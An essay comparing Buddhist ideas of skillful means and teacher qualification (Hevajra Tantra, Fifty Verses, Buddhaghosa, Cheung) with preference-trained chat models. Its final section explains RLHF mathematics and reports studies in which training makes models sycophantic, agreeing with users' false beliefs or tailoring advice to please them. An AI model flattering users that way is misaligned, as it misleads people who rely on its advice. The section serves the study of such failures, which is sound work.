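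Water and milk are separate until someone mixes them, so the comparison suits a practitioner who starts with means and wisdom as two things and combines them into one. It leaves open whether the two were ever really separate.

The tantra translated in 84000's *Emergence from Sampuṭa* (2020) draws on about sixteen earlier works, and 84000 counts Anaṅgavajra's treatise among them. In a part on insight and skillful means, the tantra's speaker teaches that nobody can directly attain awakening without both, which Kamalaśīla and Atiśa could also have accepted.

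Hevajra calls the woman wisdom and the man means, and then describes an "innate" state in which there is neither. This state is the awakened nature present in every being, although most do not recognize it. He defines the mind of awakening as "Emptiness and compassion indivisible."

His questioner, the bodhisattva Vajragarbha, reasonably asks why practitioners need to visualize the deity in detail if they later rest in a state without any such meditation. Hevajra replies that there would be no bliss without a body, just as nobody would know a flower's scent without the flower. His point is that practitioners cannot reach wisdom by discarding the visible, practical side of the path.

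Vimalakīrti treats means and wisdom as things a bodhisattva can acquire separately. In an awakened mind as Hevajra describes it, neither could occur without the other, just as a curved line that is hollow on one side must bulge on the other. For an awakened friend of the widow who is selling her house, seeing her clearly would already be responding to her, with no separate step of choosing a reply.

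### Whether skill without insight is only a lookalike

If means and wisdom are one in an awakened mind, an unrealized teacher's skill at reading people may merely resemble a buddha's skillful means rather than amount to half of what a buddha has.

Skill and insight could be inseparable in a buddha while other people have real skill from another source, so their union alone doesn't show that all skill requires insight. Similarly, the heat and light of a candle flame come from a single process and can't be separated, but a stone that has been lying in the sun can warm a cold hand just as well without giving off light.

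A defender of the stronger claim can reserve the word *upāya* for skill that comes from an awakened mind. That definition excludes the unrealized teacher's skill but leaves open how that skill affects students.

The Hevajra Tantra says that a person who understands poisons can use an otherwise lethal dose of poison as an antidote. It applies this to passion, which binds people but can also free them if they combine it with the right means. By this analogy, two teachers could give the same instruction, and one student would recover while the other got worse, because only one teacher understood the instruction. A teacher who only imitates a skilled one would therefore be dangerous, and an onlooker might not notice the difference. But people learn which doses cure by watching patients, and the tantra contains no comparable record of how students fared. A poison expert's knowledge is also closer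 to medical training than to insight into emptiness, so the comparison doesn't establish which kind of knowledge a teacher needs.

The *Sampuṭa* shows a problem with using a symbol in place of an argument. The speaker teaches that awakening requires both insight (*prajñā*) and skillful means, then concludes that a practitioner must not abandon his *prajñā*, which is also the tantric term for his female partner in a sexual rite. This conclusion follows only if the reader already equates the woman with insight. An image of a couple can remind people that compassion and insight belong together, but it can't show that a particular man needs a particular woman to become wise, or that playing the male part has made him compassionate.

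The *Hevajra Tantra* forbids deception, which bears directly on manipulation. A practitioner who has mastered certain powers "can do anything improper, though, except for deceive beings", and someone who only harms others will not succeed. Taken literally, the ban on deception is stricter than the *Vimalakīrti Sūtra*, whose hero pretends to be ill.

Taking Hevajra literally is risky, however. Elsewhere he tells his followers to kill, to speak untrue words and to take what nobody has given them. He explains that "killing" means concentrating the mind on one point, and that the "untrue words" are the promise to liberate the world. He also teaches a code in which ordinary words stand for secret substances and acts, and warns initiates that they break their commitments if they fail to use it. A reader without a guide could easily misjudge which instructions are literal.

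This is one reason Vajrayāna depends so heavily on teachers. Hevajra adds that nobody can explain the innate state to another person, and that people come to know it for themselves by attending to what their master transmits. A commentary from the Lama Yeshe Wisdom Archive is more practical, saying that tantra stresses devotion to the guru because its techniques are extremely difficult and complicated.

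### The qualifications of a tantric teacher

The standard summary of the qualities of a tantric teacher is the *Fifty Verses on the Guru*, a short Indian poem traditionally attributed to Aśvaghoṣa. In the English version in Thekchen Choling's *Fifty Stanzas on the Spiritual Teacher*, the poet tells a sensible student to refuse anyone who lacks compassion or is angry, vicious, arrogant, possessive, undisciplined or boastful. A good teacher is stable, patient, honest and compassionate, knows the scriptures, is an expert in tantric ritual, and doesn't hide his faults or pretend to virtues he lacks.

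A student could check most of this by spending enough time around the teacher. The "ten suchnesses" in which the teacher must be expert are ritual skills, as the 17th Karmapa, Ogyen Trinley Dorje, who heads the Karma Kagyu school of Tibetan Buddhism, explained in a lecture. This item sounds the most like realization because "suchness" is a common Buddhist word for reality as it is. Arya Kshema's *Fifty Verses on the Guru ● Day Two* (2025) lists the ten, which include mandalas, mantras, hand gestures, dance steps, sitting postures and fire offerings. Tsongkhapa, the founder of the Gelug school, held that a master of the highest tantras must also know a second, secret set. In the same lecture, the Karmapa quoted an older list, from the Mahāyāna treatise *Ornament of the Sūtras*, which requires a teacher who "has realized suchness". On this point, the general Mahāyāna list requires more insight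 than the tantric poem does.

The *Treasury of Knowledge*, a Tibetan encyclopedia, has a list similar to the poem's. According to Kagyu Office, it requires an unbroken lineage, kept vows, practical instructions handed down through the lineage, knowledge of the texts and compassion. It does not mention realization separately, although people might hope that the lineage guarantees it.

A Vajrayāna teacher is expected to fit the teaching to the student. One Tibetan commentator interprets the ability to explain mantras as being able to explain them differently to students of high, middling and low capacity. In Kagyu Office's *Fifty Verses on the Guru • Day One* (2025), the Karmapa cites his distant predecessor Dusum Khyenpa, who said that a master without *prajñā* (wisdom) will not know how to teach to suit students' minds, because their inclinations and interests vary so much.

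This supports the claim that adaptation requires insight less directly than it seems to. The Karmapa brings it up while discussing a teacher's learning, just after quoting commentaries that explain a guru's *prajñā* as discernment, the ability to tell good from bad. A well-read, perceptive teacher could have that without having realized emptiness. When the Karmapa turns to deceit, he credits compassion, rather than *prajñā*, with preventing it. Teachers who have compassion for their students will naturally be honest, he says, while those without it may want to fool people. In the symbolism of the vajra and bell, compassion belongs with means.

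He also says in Arya Kshema's *50 Verses on the Guru • Day 8* (2025) that a guru may be an ordinary person, and that the tantras do not require a guru to be a buddha or to have reached the bodhisattva levels. In the usual Mahāyāna account, the first of those levels begins with direct insight into emptiness, so someone without that insight can qualify as a tantric guru.

Yet the Karmapa also repeats the view of Gampopa, an early master of his school, that students cannot see the nature of their own minds through instructions alone and need the blessings of a guru who has realized it. The two positions are compatible if students need different teachers at different times. The *Treasury of Knowledge* says that beginners mostly follow ordinary people and that more advanced students follow bodhisattvas and buddhas. Masters of the old Kadampa school thought the ordinary guru kinder, because he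 feeds students when they are starving, while the exalted guru arrives when they are nearly full.

### Examination before commitment, devotion after

Because the bond is serious, the *Fifty Verses* tells teacher and student to examine each other before they enter it. Study Buddhism's *LTF 52* says that classical texts recommend spending as long as nine or twelve years on this, and that many Westerners commit much too soon. Arya Kshema's *Spring Teaching 2024 • Fifty Verses on the Guru • Day 2* (2024) reports advice from the Indian master Nāropa and from Gungthangpa that a guru should teach the *Fifty Verses* before accepting a student, so that the student knows what the relationship will involve.

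The Karmapa tells students not to rely on titles such as "lama" or "Rinpoche", including his own, or on someone else's recommendation. What pleases a teacher is one useful sign of whether he is qualified. In Dakini Translations' *Student Should Have Stable and Humble Attitude Like a Child, Vajra, Mountain* (2025), the Karmapa suggests that an unqualified guru may be happier the more a student gives him, while nothing pleases a qualified one more than the student's practice.

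Realization is much harder to examine. Dakini Translations' *‘Courageous Heroic’ Examination of a Qualified Vajrayāna Student and Guru* (2024) presents both the duty to examine a teacher and a saying of the Buddha that individuals should not evaluate one another, because only someone like him can do it. The Karmapa adds that authentic gurus hide their qualities, and that students need merit to see them. A master who hides his qualities could therefore look the same as a teacher who has none. Over years of observation, a student can learn whether a teacher is patient or greedy, but may never learn what he has realized.

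After the commitment, the student's duties change sharply. The poet warns that those who despise their teacher will suffer disease, violent death and rebirth in hell. He says students should be willing to give up their families and their lives for the teacher, and should never regard him as different from Vajradhara, the buddha whom tantric Buddhists revere as the source of their teachings. The Karmapa says students who notice a few faults in the teacher after committing themselves should not complain or lose faith, and should not disrespect even a bad guru.

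He defends this mainly by its benefit to the student. Blessings come through the guru in proportion to the student's faith, so it helps the student to see the guru as a buddha whether or not he is one. On this reasoning, the student's view of the guru works like a skillful means, because it can be useful without being literally true. The student also applies this view to the person whose judgment he relies on.

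This is why a teacher's realization matters more in Vajrayāna than elsewhere in Buddhism. The practices work with passions that can harm people, and the texts contain instructions that nobody should follow literally without guidance. The student has also promised not to criticize the teacher for his faults, which removes one way of catching his mistakes. The tradition asks students to defer to the teacher as they would to a buddha, but a learned, decent person who knows the rituals can meet its lists of qualifications. The Karmapa complains that some lamas teach students to do whatever the guru says and then make them do wrong.

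The *Fifty Verses* allows a student who lacks the knowledge or ability to carry out an instruction to explain politely why he cannot comply. In this translation, this exception to obedience covers only inability, so a student who thought an order was wrong would have to interpret it loosely to justify refusing.

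## The case that an unrealized teacher can still guide well

Theravāda Buddhists have long had an answer to the shortage of realized teachers. In the fifth century, the monk Buddhaghosa wrote the *Visuddhimagga* ("Path of Purification"), which became their standard manual of practice. In it he lists, in order of preference, the teachers a monk should ask to learn meditation. The Buddha comes first, as the only teacher with every quality of a "good friend". With the Buddha gone, the monk should go to one of the eighty great disciples, and after them to an arhat who awakened through the same meditation subject the monk wants to learn.

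If there is no arhat, the monk should look for someone at one of the three lower stages of awakening (non-returner, once-returner or stream-enterer). Below these, all the candidates are ordinary people. The highest-ranked are those who have attained *jhāna*, a state of deep meditative absorption. Next are scholars who know all three divisions of the Pali canon, then two, then one. Last is a conscientious person who knows a single collection of texts and its commentary.

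Buddhaghosa accepts this last teacher because such a person guards the tradition and follows "the teachers' opinion rather than his own". The Pali word for "conscientious", *lajjī*, means having a sense of shame. Such a teacher would be ashamed to present a guess as the Buddha's teaching. Knowing the texts is therefore only part of the qualification, and a chatbot doesn't qualify just because it can recite them.

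An unrealized teacher can't test a new instruction against what he has seen for himself, as a realized teacher can, but he can pass on instructions that realized people have left behind and refrain from improvising. This fidelity and restraint partly make up for the insight he lacks, though they leave him less free to adapt. When a pupil has a difficulty that no text covers, a realized teacher may devise something new, while a conscientious unrealized teacher has to admit that he doesn't know.

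In *Transmitting the Dhamma*, Jootla (1998) describes how unrealized teachers guard against error. They consult their own teachers when they are uncertain and check doubtful points against the Buddha's discourses and the commentaries. She contrasts them with an untrained person whose sincere compassion for a dying friend leads him to try to teach the friend insight meditation without first preparing him in morality and concentration.

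Fidelity to a tradition protects students only as far as the tradition is right, and Buddhaghosa does not trust everything he inherited. He describes how to recognize people's temperaments from the way they walk, eat and sweep a floor. An angry person, for example, grips the broom tightly and throws up sand on both sides. But he warns that these directions are not all in the texts or the commentaries, rest on the opinion of teachers, and lack authority. An angry man can walk gracefully if he tries. The scriptures and their commentaries therefore outrank the teachers' opinion, which the lowest-ranking teacher is supposed to follow.

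A higher-ranking teacher does not necessarily teach a wider range of practices, either. Buddhaghosa says that realized teachers will describe only the path they have reached themselves. A learned teacher, who has questioned many others, shows a broad track, "like a big elephant going through a stretch of jungle", and can explain what is suitable and unsuitable. An arhat who awakened by contemplating corpses might have little to offer a pupil who is only terrified by them. Buddhaghosa still puts the arhat first, but he thinks learning helps a teacher fit a practice to a person in a way that realization alone does not.

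### Asking the pupil

Buddhaghosa recognizes forty meditation subjects and six temperaments. He recommends contemplating corpses for greedy people, loving-kindness for angry ones, and attention to the breath for the deluded and those with scattered thoughts. He also matches lodgings to temperament. The greedy monk should live in a dilapidated hut full of bats and eat from a bowl as unappetizing as a skull, while the angry monk gets a clean room that smells of flowers. Buddhaghosa bases these choices on what each monk needs, whether or not the monk would like them.

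To guide a pupil well, a teacher has to know the pupil's temperament. A teacher who can read minds can see it directly. In the *Vimalakīrti Sūtra*, Pūrṇa concludes that people who cannot see others' thoughts should not teach at all, but Buddhaghosa tells such teachers to ask the pupil what his temperament is, what states of mind he usually has, what he likes to think about, and which meditation subject his mind favors.

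A pupil may answer wrongly, as when an angry man says that he merely has high standards. Buddhaghosa's scheme can still work despite some of these mistakes, because he holds that every wholesome practice weakens greed and the other faults to some extent, whoever does it. He points out that the Buddha gave one person, Rāhula, seven different meditation subjects. He also recommends a few generally useful subjects to monks of any temperament, including mindfulness of death and loving-kindness toward the monastic community.

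If almost everything on a teacher's list helps, the teacher can misjudge the pupil somewhat and probably still choose something helpful. The friends of the widow who is selling her house have no such list, and if they misjudge her, she may lose the house. Buddhaghosa's confidence in ordinary teachers therefore applies to general advice only where a mistake would do little harm or the person could easily undo it.

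### Authority in the teaching

Mahāyāna Buddhists have their own reason not to make everything depend on the teacher's attainment. Harrison (2003), in *Relying on the Dharma and not the Person*, discusses a short sūtra on the "four reliances", which are guidelines for judging teachings that come down from the past:

- Rely on the teaching, not on the person who teaches it.
- Rely on the meaning, not on the words.
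- Rely on sūtras with an explicit meaning, not on those that need interpretation.
- Rely on direct knowledge, not on ordinary discursive consciousness.

Harrison stresses that each guideline ranks one thing above another without dismissing the lower one, so teachers still matter, but less than what they teach. According to the 84000 glossary, the list also appears in the *Vimalakīrti Sūtra*. In verses quoted in The Daily Enlightenment's *The Four Reliances* (2011), the Tibetan scholar Mipham writes that freedom comes from the path, not from the person who teaches it, so it does not matter what the speaker is like if the teaching is well presented.

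A student who follows this advice can accept a sound instruction from a flawed teacher without deciding what the teacher has realized. This is nearly the opposite of the Vajrayāna student's duty to see the guru as a buddha.

The reliances do not fully justify following an unrealized teacher, however, because the last of them calls for direct knowledge, which he lacks. The *Akshayamatinirdesha*, in the English version from Wisdom Library, adds to the difficulty by defining "meaning" as something close to insight. It counts teaching generosity and self-control as the letter, and knowing that they have no nature of their own as the meaning. All eighty-four thousand of the Buddha's teachings are also the letter, and the meaning cannot be put into words.

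By that standard, Buddhaghosa's conscientious scholar passes on the words of the teaching and hopes that the student will find their meaning. He can do this reliably as long as he leaves the words unchanged. If he changes them to suit a listener, he needs some way to tell whether they still lead to the same realization, which he has not had himself. This best explains why a teacher who relies on fidelity to the text has to accept limits on adaptation.

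The Pali canon also has a short list of conditions for teaching. In *About Udāyin (On Teaching the Dhamma)*, a translation of the *Udāyī Sutta*, the Buddha's attendant Ānanda tells him that the monk Udāyin is teaching a large crowd of householders. The Buddha answers that teaching others is not easy and that a teacher should first establish five qualities. Insight Meditation Center's *Udayi Sutta* gives these as resolutions to speak step by step, for practical reasons, from kindness, without seeking material reward, and without wounding oneself or anyone else. Tan suspects that the Buddha disapproved of Udāyin's teaching, because the Buddha usually praises a monk who is doing something well and here says nothing about him.

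Translators disagree about the phrase "practical reasons". The notes in dhamma.gift's *The Book of the Fives* quote the Pali commentary, which takes it to mean showing the reason for each point. If the commentary is right, the Buddha asked teachers to give listeners reasons they could judge, which guards against manipulation as well as error. The five conditions are all resolutions, and awakening is not among them. An ordinary person can make these resolutions, though a vain or greedy one may find them hard to keep.

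A teacher who refuses payment may still want approval. Jootla quotes another discourse, in which the Buddha calls a monk's teaching impure if he hopes that listeners will be satisfied with "my Dhamma" and will say so. A monk whose teaching is pure hopes that they will understand it and put it into practice. Jootla assumes that both monks repeat the Buddha's words correctly. A teacher can therefore be faithful to the texts and still go wrong by choosing the passages a crowd enjoys. The restraint that replaces insight has to cover the wish for approval too.

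### Cheung's case for ordinary helpers

Buddhaghosa's lowest-ranking teacher at least has a canon to follow. Cheung is interested in people who may have nothing of the kind and want to help a friend or a village. He thinks they can use skillful means, and he identifies four dangers:

- Hubris, in which helpers place themselves above the people they are helping. Cheung does not consider this unethical in itself, but he thinks it makes the worst kind of paternalism possible.
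- Paternalism, or interfering with people against their will for their own good. It is most objectionable when the helper coerces or deceives adults who can reason perfectly well.
- Projection, in which helpers assume that others need or want what they themselves would.
- Failure, because the help may simply not work.

In one of Aesop's fables, a farmer finds a snake stiff with cold and warms it against his chest, and it revives and kills him. Cheung reads the story as a warning about how to help, rather than the usual warning about whom to help, because the farmer assumed that a snake in winter wanted what he would have wanted.

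His real example comes from Zambia in the 1970s, where Ernesto Sirolli worked for an Italian aid organization that wanted to teach local people to grow tomatoes in their fertile soil. The local people were not interested. The Italians grew the tomatoes with great effort, and hippos ate the crop overnight. The Zambians then explained that this was why they did not concentrate on farming. Sirolli later made it a rule to go only where people invited him.

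Cheung traces the dangers to helpers not knowing how to help or not knowing their audience. The Italians knew how to grow tomatoes, but they had not found out why the Zambians didn't. The American Zen teacher Bernie Glassman did better by asking homeless people what they needed. They were more concerned about childcare and receiving mail and phone calls than about jobs, which an outsider might have put first. Glassman's Zen training may have made him more willing to ask, but someone with no insight into emptiness could have asked the same question and received the same answer.

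Cheung thinks ordinary people must help others despite their limited insight, because waiting for perfect insight would waste opportunities. This is his reply to Morgan and Keown, who would leave skillful means to advanced bodhisattvas. Part of his reason is that people influence one another whether they mean to or not. He borrows an example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who write about how the presentation of choices affects decisions. Whoever sets out the food in a cafeteria changes what people eat, and moving an item to a better position can increase how often people choose it by 25%. Since the food has to be arranged somehow, it might as well be arranged in a way that does people good. Thaler and Sunstein want such influence to be open and to leave people other options.

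The widow's friends are in a similar position, because they would tell her something even by changing the subject. So nobody can follow a rule against influencing others before awakening. This doesn't justify every method of influence, however, since the cafeteria manager has to put the fruit somewhere but can do that without lying about the cake.

Cheung's hardest case involves a lie. A friend who smokes keeps postponing her plan to quit, and she has become attracted to a non-smoker you both know. You could tell her that he refuses to date smokers, although you don't know whether this is true. Cheung suggests asking yourself whether she has requested help, whether deception is necessary, how she would react if she found out, and whether you are projecting your own wishes onto her. He says that whether to tell the lie depends on your assessment of your friend.

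This is the weakest part of his argument, because it returns the decision to the person whose judgment is in doubt. It also rules out Glassman's method, since asking her about the plan would ruin it. Cheung describes a therapist, Milton Erickson, who helped a suicidal patient with a plan he had to hide from her, but Erickson had long clinical experience. The argument for ordinary people using skillful means is strong when they act openly but much weaker when they have to hide what they are doing.

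### Skillful means as a practice for everyone

Two other writers support Cheung's view that skillful means are not only for the highly advanced. Reeves (1998), in *Appropriate Means as an Ethical Doctrine in the Lotus Sūtra*, argues that the *Lotus* teaches people to do what is good instead of what is expedient, and defines the good as what will actually help someone else. He identifies doing good in this sense with bodhisattva practice. Under this definition, we can judge anyone's advice by whether it helped, whatever their attainment.

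Reeves also believes that no doctrine, practice or set of words is final, since each belongs to a concrete situation. This gives a teacher a reason to put inherited teachings aside when they aren't helping, whereas Buddhaghosa's conscientious teacher is safe because he keeps to them. Reeves's test works best in hindsight, but a teacher about to depart from the texts needs to know beforehand what will help, and for that he has to close Cheung's two gaps.

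Leighton (2009) takes his model from Avalokiteśvara, the bodhisattva of compassion. Buddhist artists often give this figure a thousand hands, many holding tools such as ropes, flowers and hatchets, and sometimes eleven heads for seeing people from different viewpoints. Leighton concludes that practitioners should listen, learn a variety of methods and avoid clinging to any one. He thinks their skill can develop as they go, which fits a gradual view of wisdom better than a rule that nobody may start without being wise.

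Some Western Buddhists object that skillful means let the ends justify the means. Leighton replies that a bodhisattva's vow to benefit all beings governs how the skill is used and counts against harmful acts except in the most urgent and unusual circumstances. The vow should restrain a selfish person, but it would have done little to help the tomato project, whose organizers already meant well.

Leighton gives a more troubling example from Chinese Buddhism, whose schools used the idea of skillful means to make sense of the many teachings that reached them from India. Each school ranked its own favorite sūtra at the top, which Leighton says could lead to a patronizing attitude toward supposedly lesser schools. The scholars who drew up these rankings were learned and devoted, and their colleagues were likely to share their preferences.

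### Whether people can see their own projections

Those who insist on realization can answer that people cannot see their own projection. Suppose one of the widow's friends is terrified of living alone. She will feel certain that the widow needs company, and she will be unable to tell this feeling from sympathy. If she follows Cheung's advice and asks herself whether she is projecting, her fear will influence her answer. On this view, only insight removes the attachment behind the projection, and a person without insight only gets better at justifying what she already wanted to do.

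This is a serious objection to relying on self-examination, but much less so when other people are involved, because they may notice a projection that the helper can't see. Asking the listener can bring in facts that the helper lacks. The widow can say that she likes the quiet, and the Zambians could have mentioned the hippos. Checking with a text, a teacher or a colleague can catch a mistake that helper and listener share. If both fail, a listener who is free to refuse can still limit the damage. A helper can do all of this without being awakened, as long as she is willing to hear the answer.

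Teachers can also know their limits even if they cannot see their motives. Buddhadhamma's *Virtuous Friendship*, part of a modern Theravāda handbook, counts learned people among those who can guide others. It describes a virtuous person as someone who knows his own abilities and level of insight, and how people differ. A vain teacher who never notices his vanity can still know that he has not attained *jhāna* and has read only one collection of texts, which is enough for him to send some pupils to other teachers.

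Jootla allows ordinary people to teach under supervision, but says that the Buddha's remark about the man sinking in mud sets an extremely high standard for teachers who can help others reach awakening. These positions are consistent if teaching includes more than pulling people out of the mud. A man stuck in mud can still repeat directions to firm ground, provided he got them from someone who reached it and adds none of his own.

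All these safeguards depend on listeners who speak freely, and Buddhaghosa gives less support for that. He wants a teacher who accepts being spoken to, and he lets a sick pupil ask for a lesson at a different hour. But he also tells a new pupil to go straight to the teacher's dwelling, because hostile monks might speak against the teacher and turn the pupil back. This advice could keep the pupil from hearing monks who have good reasons for their criticism.

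The pupil then formally gives himself over to the teacher. In the passage at tipitaka.theravada.su, Buddhaghosa explains that a pupil who has not done this resists correction and goes wherever he likes. He tells approvingly of three monks who offered to die for their teacher's benefit, one of them by falling from a cliff. The teacher judged them capable of progress and instructed them, and all three became arhats. Pupils in that state of mind will answer a teacher's questions, but they are unlikely to tell him that his advice is bad. A defense of ordinary teachers based on the *Visuddhimagga* is therefore stronger if it drops this practice or reserves it for teachers who need less correcting.

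A conversation can fail even when teacher and pupil speak freely. A teacher who wants a brilliant disciple may meet a pupil who wants to be one, and each will confirm what the other hopes. Only someone outside the conversation is likely to notice, so a teacher who still answers to his own teacher is safer than one who no longer does.

### How much each teacher could adapt

Suppose a man who has quarreled with his brother over their father's farm asks for a meditation subject. He wants to contemplate corpses because he has heard that serious people do. Buddhaghosa recommends that practice for greedy people and loving-kindness for angry ones, so loving-kindness would suit this man better. Buddhaghosa does not specify how freely each rank of teacher may adapt, so the last column of the table below extends his reasoning. The last row adds the kind of helper Cheung has in mind.

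| Teacher | What the teacher has to go on | Adaptation this could justify |
|---|---|---|
| The Buddha | Complete knowledge of the man and of what will happen to him | Any method, including an errand whose purpose he hides |
| Arhat who can read minds | A clear view of the man's anger, and experience of the path he followed himself | Choosing a practice without questioning the man, and devising new instructions within that path |
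| Arhat without this power, or someone at a lower stage of awakening | Experience of the path as far as he has reached, and the man's answers | Fitting the instructions closely after asking, and referring him elsewhere for unfamiliar practices |
| Ordinary person with *jhāna* | Experience of deep concentration, and the man's answers | Adjusting the details of a practice the teacher knows well |
| Scholar of the whole canon | Many texts and teachers, and the man's answers | Choosing among all forty subjects and explaining the choice, but inventing none |
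| Conscientious person who knows one collection | One set of texts with its commentary, the teacher's own teachers, and the man's answers | Offering a generally useful practice, changing the examples and the pace, and referring harder questions |
| Friend with no training | Familiarity with the man and his family | Listening, asking, and helping openly with the quarrel |

The scholar can choose among more practices than an arhat who knows only his own path, so freedom to adapt does not shrink evenly from the top of the table to the bottom. But the justification for acting on a private view of the man without consulting him does shrink. A hidden errand is defensible only in the top row, where the teacher knows how it will end. The scholar would also struggle to use his own texts to defend a lie. Cheung cites a Pali discourse in which the Buddha considers which statements are worth making,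 and the translator Thanissaro Bhikkhu points out that the Buddha never raises the possibility of a statement that is false but beneficial.

If the man goes to the conscientious teacher who has one collection, the teacher can explain why the tradition recommends loving-kindness for anger and suggest he try it. The man may still prefer to contemplate corpses, and the teacher can tell him who teaches that practice. If he tries loving-kindness and comes back a month later angrier than before, the teacher should ask what happened and consult his own teacher instead of making up a remedy. The untrained friend may know that the brother has already offered to divide the farm and that nobody has told the man.

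## The case that a model trained on approval reflects what users reward

Buddhaghosa describes a conscientious teacher who would be ashamed to change the teaching to please a pupil. A chat model is trained on more texts than any of the scholars he describes had studied, and it can reword them for whoever is asking. Critics of preference training worry that it fits the rewording to what users reward.

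People who make the strongest version of this case accept that a model may pick up from a few lines what a user fears and has already decided, and fit its reply closely to that person. But developers reward the model for replies that people like, so it learns to write replies that please them. These replies look like skillful means because they are gentle with the grieving and brisk with the impatient, but training has shaped them to earn high ratings.

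*Institutional AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as approval-seeking that training instills. It says that sycophancy "hides inside helpfulness" because agreeable answers seem kind and cooperative and so pass the usual tests. Li and colleagues write that models also show empathy in a repetitive way, validating and paraphrasing users' feelings much the same from one conversation to the next, which can comfort people or reinforce claims that nobody has checked.

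### From ratings to replies

The reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of replies. Developers usually assume that the chance of picking one reply over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard form of this assumption, a difference of 0.2 means raters pick the higher-scoring reply about 55% of the time, and a difference of 2 means about 88%.

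If developers simply adjusted the language model to score as high as possible, it could drift toward replies that score well for bad reasons. Lambert gives the example of a model repeating rare scraps of text that happen to raise the score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the one that has already learned from examples of good answers. The training target is then

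$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}.$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of how much more likely training has made each reply, averaged over the trained model's replies.

Making a reply more likely gains its reward but costs β times that logarithm. The best possible model is one in which moving a little probability from one reply to another no longer helps. That happens when reward minus cost is the same for every reply, and solving for the probabilities gives

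$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here x is the user's message, y is a reply, r is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. After training, a reply's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Real training only approximates this.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes β as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A large β keeps the trained model close to the starting one. As β approaches zero, the trained model comes to give only the highest-scoring replies among those the starting model could give.

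### Two widows and one doubtful buyer

Suppose two widows each ask a model whether to sell a house to the same questionable buyer. The model can agree or warn against it. Agreeing does 0.2 units of good, because it comforts the widow, and warning does 0.6. The starting model gives each answer half the time, so its expected good is 0.40. We set β to 0.1.

The first widow likes agreement. She rates the agreeing reply 0.7 and the warning 0.5. Dividing by β gives 7 and 5, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2), or about 7.4. The second widow likes candor. She rates the agreeing reply 0.3 and the warning 0.7, so training multiplies the odds of a warning by exp(4), or about 55.

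| | Widow who likes agreement | Widow who likes candor |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of agreement | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Rating of warning | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chance that the trained model agrees | 88% | 2% |
| Chance that it warns | 12% | 98% |
| Expected good, starting from 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.59 |

Judged by the ratings, the model adapted perfectly to both women's tastes, but they needed the warning equally. The second widow got good advice because she happens to like the kind of advice she needs. A teacher who cared about their welfare would have warned both, perhaps in different words.

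The calculation assumes that the model can distinguish the two widows by their messages. If it could not, and learned from the average of their ratings (0.5 for agreement and 0.6 for the warning), it would warn each of them about 73% of the time, and the expected good would be about 0.49 for each. The first widow is much better off when the model can't identify her preferences, and the average for the two women is also higher. Vimalakīrti demanded that Pūrṇa read his listeners accurately, but here that ability does harm because the model uses it to please them.

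Training can also exaggerate a slight preference in the ratings. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a gap of 0.2 means the first widow would choose agreement in 55% of comparisons, yet the trained model agrees with her 88% of the time. It would agree 55% of the time with β at 1 and 98% of the time with β at 0.05.

The result also depends on the starting model. If 99.9% of its responses had warned her, the same ratings and β would leave agreement below 1%.

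### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition under which this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. When a user's message contains a false belief, some of the starting model's possible replies endorse the belief and others don't. Training increases endorsement of the belief exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among the replies that endorse it than among those that don't.

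Light training favors whichever group has the higher average reward, but under heavy training a few very high scores can outweigh a lower average. Suppose that every correction scores 0.6, nine in ten endorsements score 0.5, and the tenth, a beautifully worded reassurance, scores 1.0. Endorsements then average 0.55, less than corrections. If the starting model endorses the belief half the time, light training (β = 1) lowers that to 49%, but heavy training (β = 0.1) raises it to 85%. A developer who tried light training first would wrongly expect more training to lower it further.

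Shapira and his co-authors trace the reward gap to the raters. Only comparisons between an endorsing reply and a correcting one can create it, and strong preferences count for more than weak ones. So if raters mildly favor endorsement in most pairs but firmly reject it in a few, the reward model can still learn to score correction higher.

A reward model trained on data that cover both sides of a dispute can learn that agreeing with the user is good in general, without favoring either side. The language model will then tell people with opposite opinions that they are right. This is close to what the critics describe as skillful means used with the wrong aim.

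The same paper conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, because people who hold a misconception tend to prefer replies that confirm it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar setup, in which a reward model learned to predict when users of Meta's assistant would give a reply a "Love" reaction. Its developers chose this signal partly because, of the signals they compared, it was most strongly associated with people still using the assistant in their second week. They also found that "Love" reactions tended to go to encouraging, positive replies.

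Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor endorsement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies that went along scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model favored the mistake and fell on the others. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the change well, and on most of these questions the reward favored correcting the user.

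Ratings have another weakness that better raters would not fix. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that comparisons don't show how much people care, so two populations can make the same choices even if a given reply would benefit one much more than the other. If sixty widows slightly prefer agreement and forty badly want a warning, a count of their choices shows only sixty against forty. A model trained on such data can still do fairly well on average, but comparisons alone aren't enough to determine which reply is best. Even how strongly people prefer a reply may differ from how much good it does them.

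The difference is made worse because people usually rate advice before they find out how it turned out. In a study of shopping advice, *RLHS* (2025) reports that users' first ratings of a model trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with how well it served them.

### Adapting to the listener's openness and opinions

If the widows' example applies to models, a model will flatter users more when it knows more about them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim that invited agreement, and measured how often the models failed to challenge claims they should have challenged. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the failure rate by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points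 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the user.

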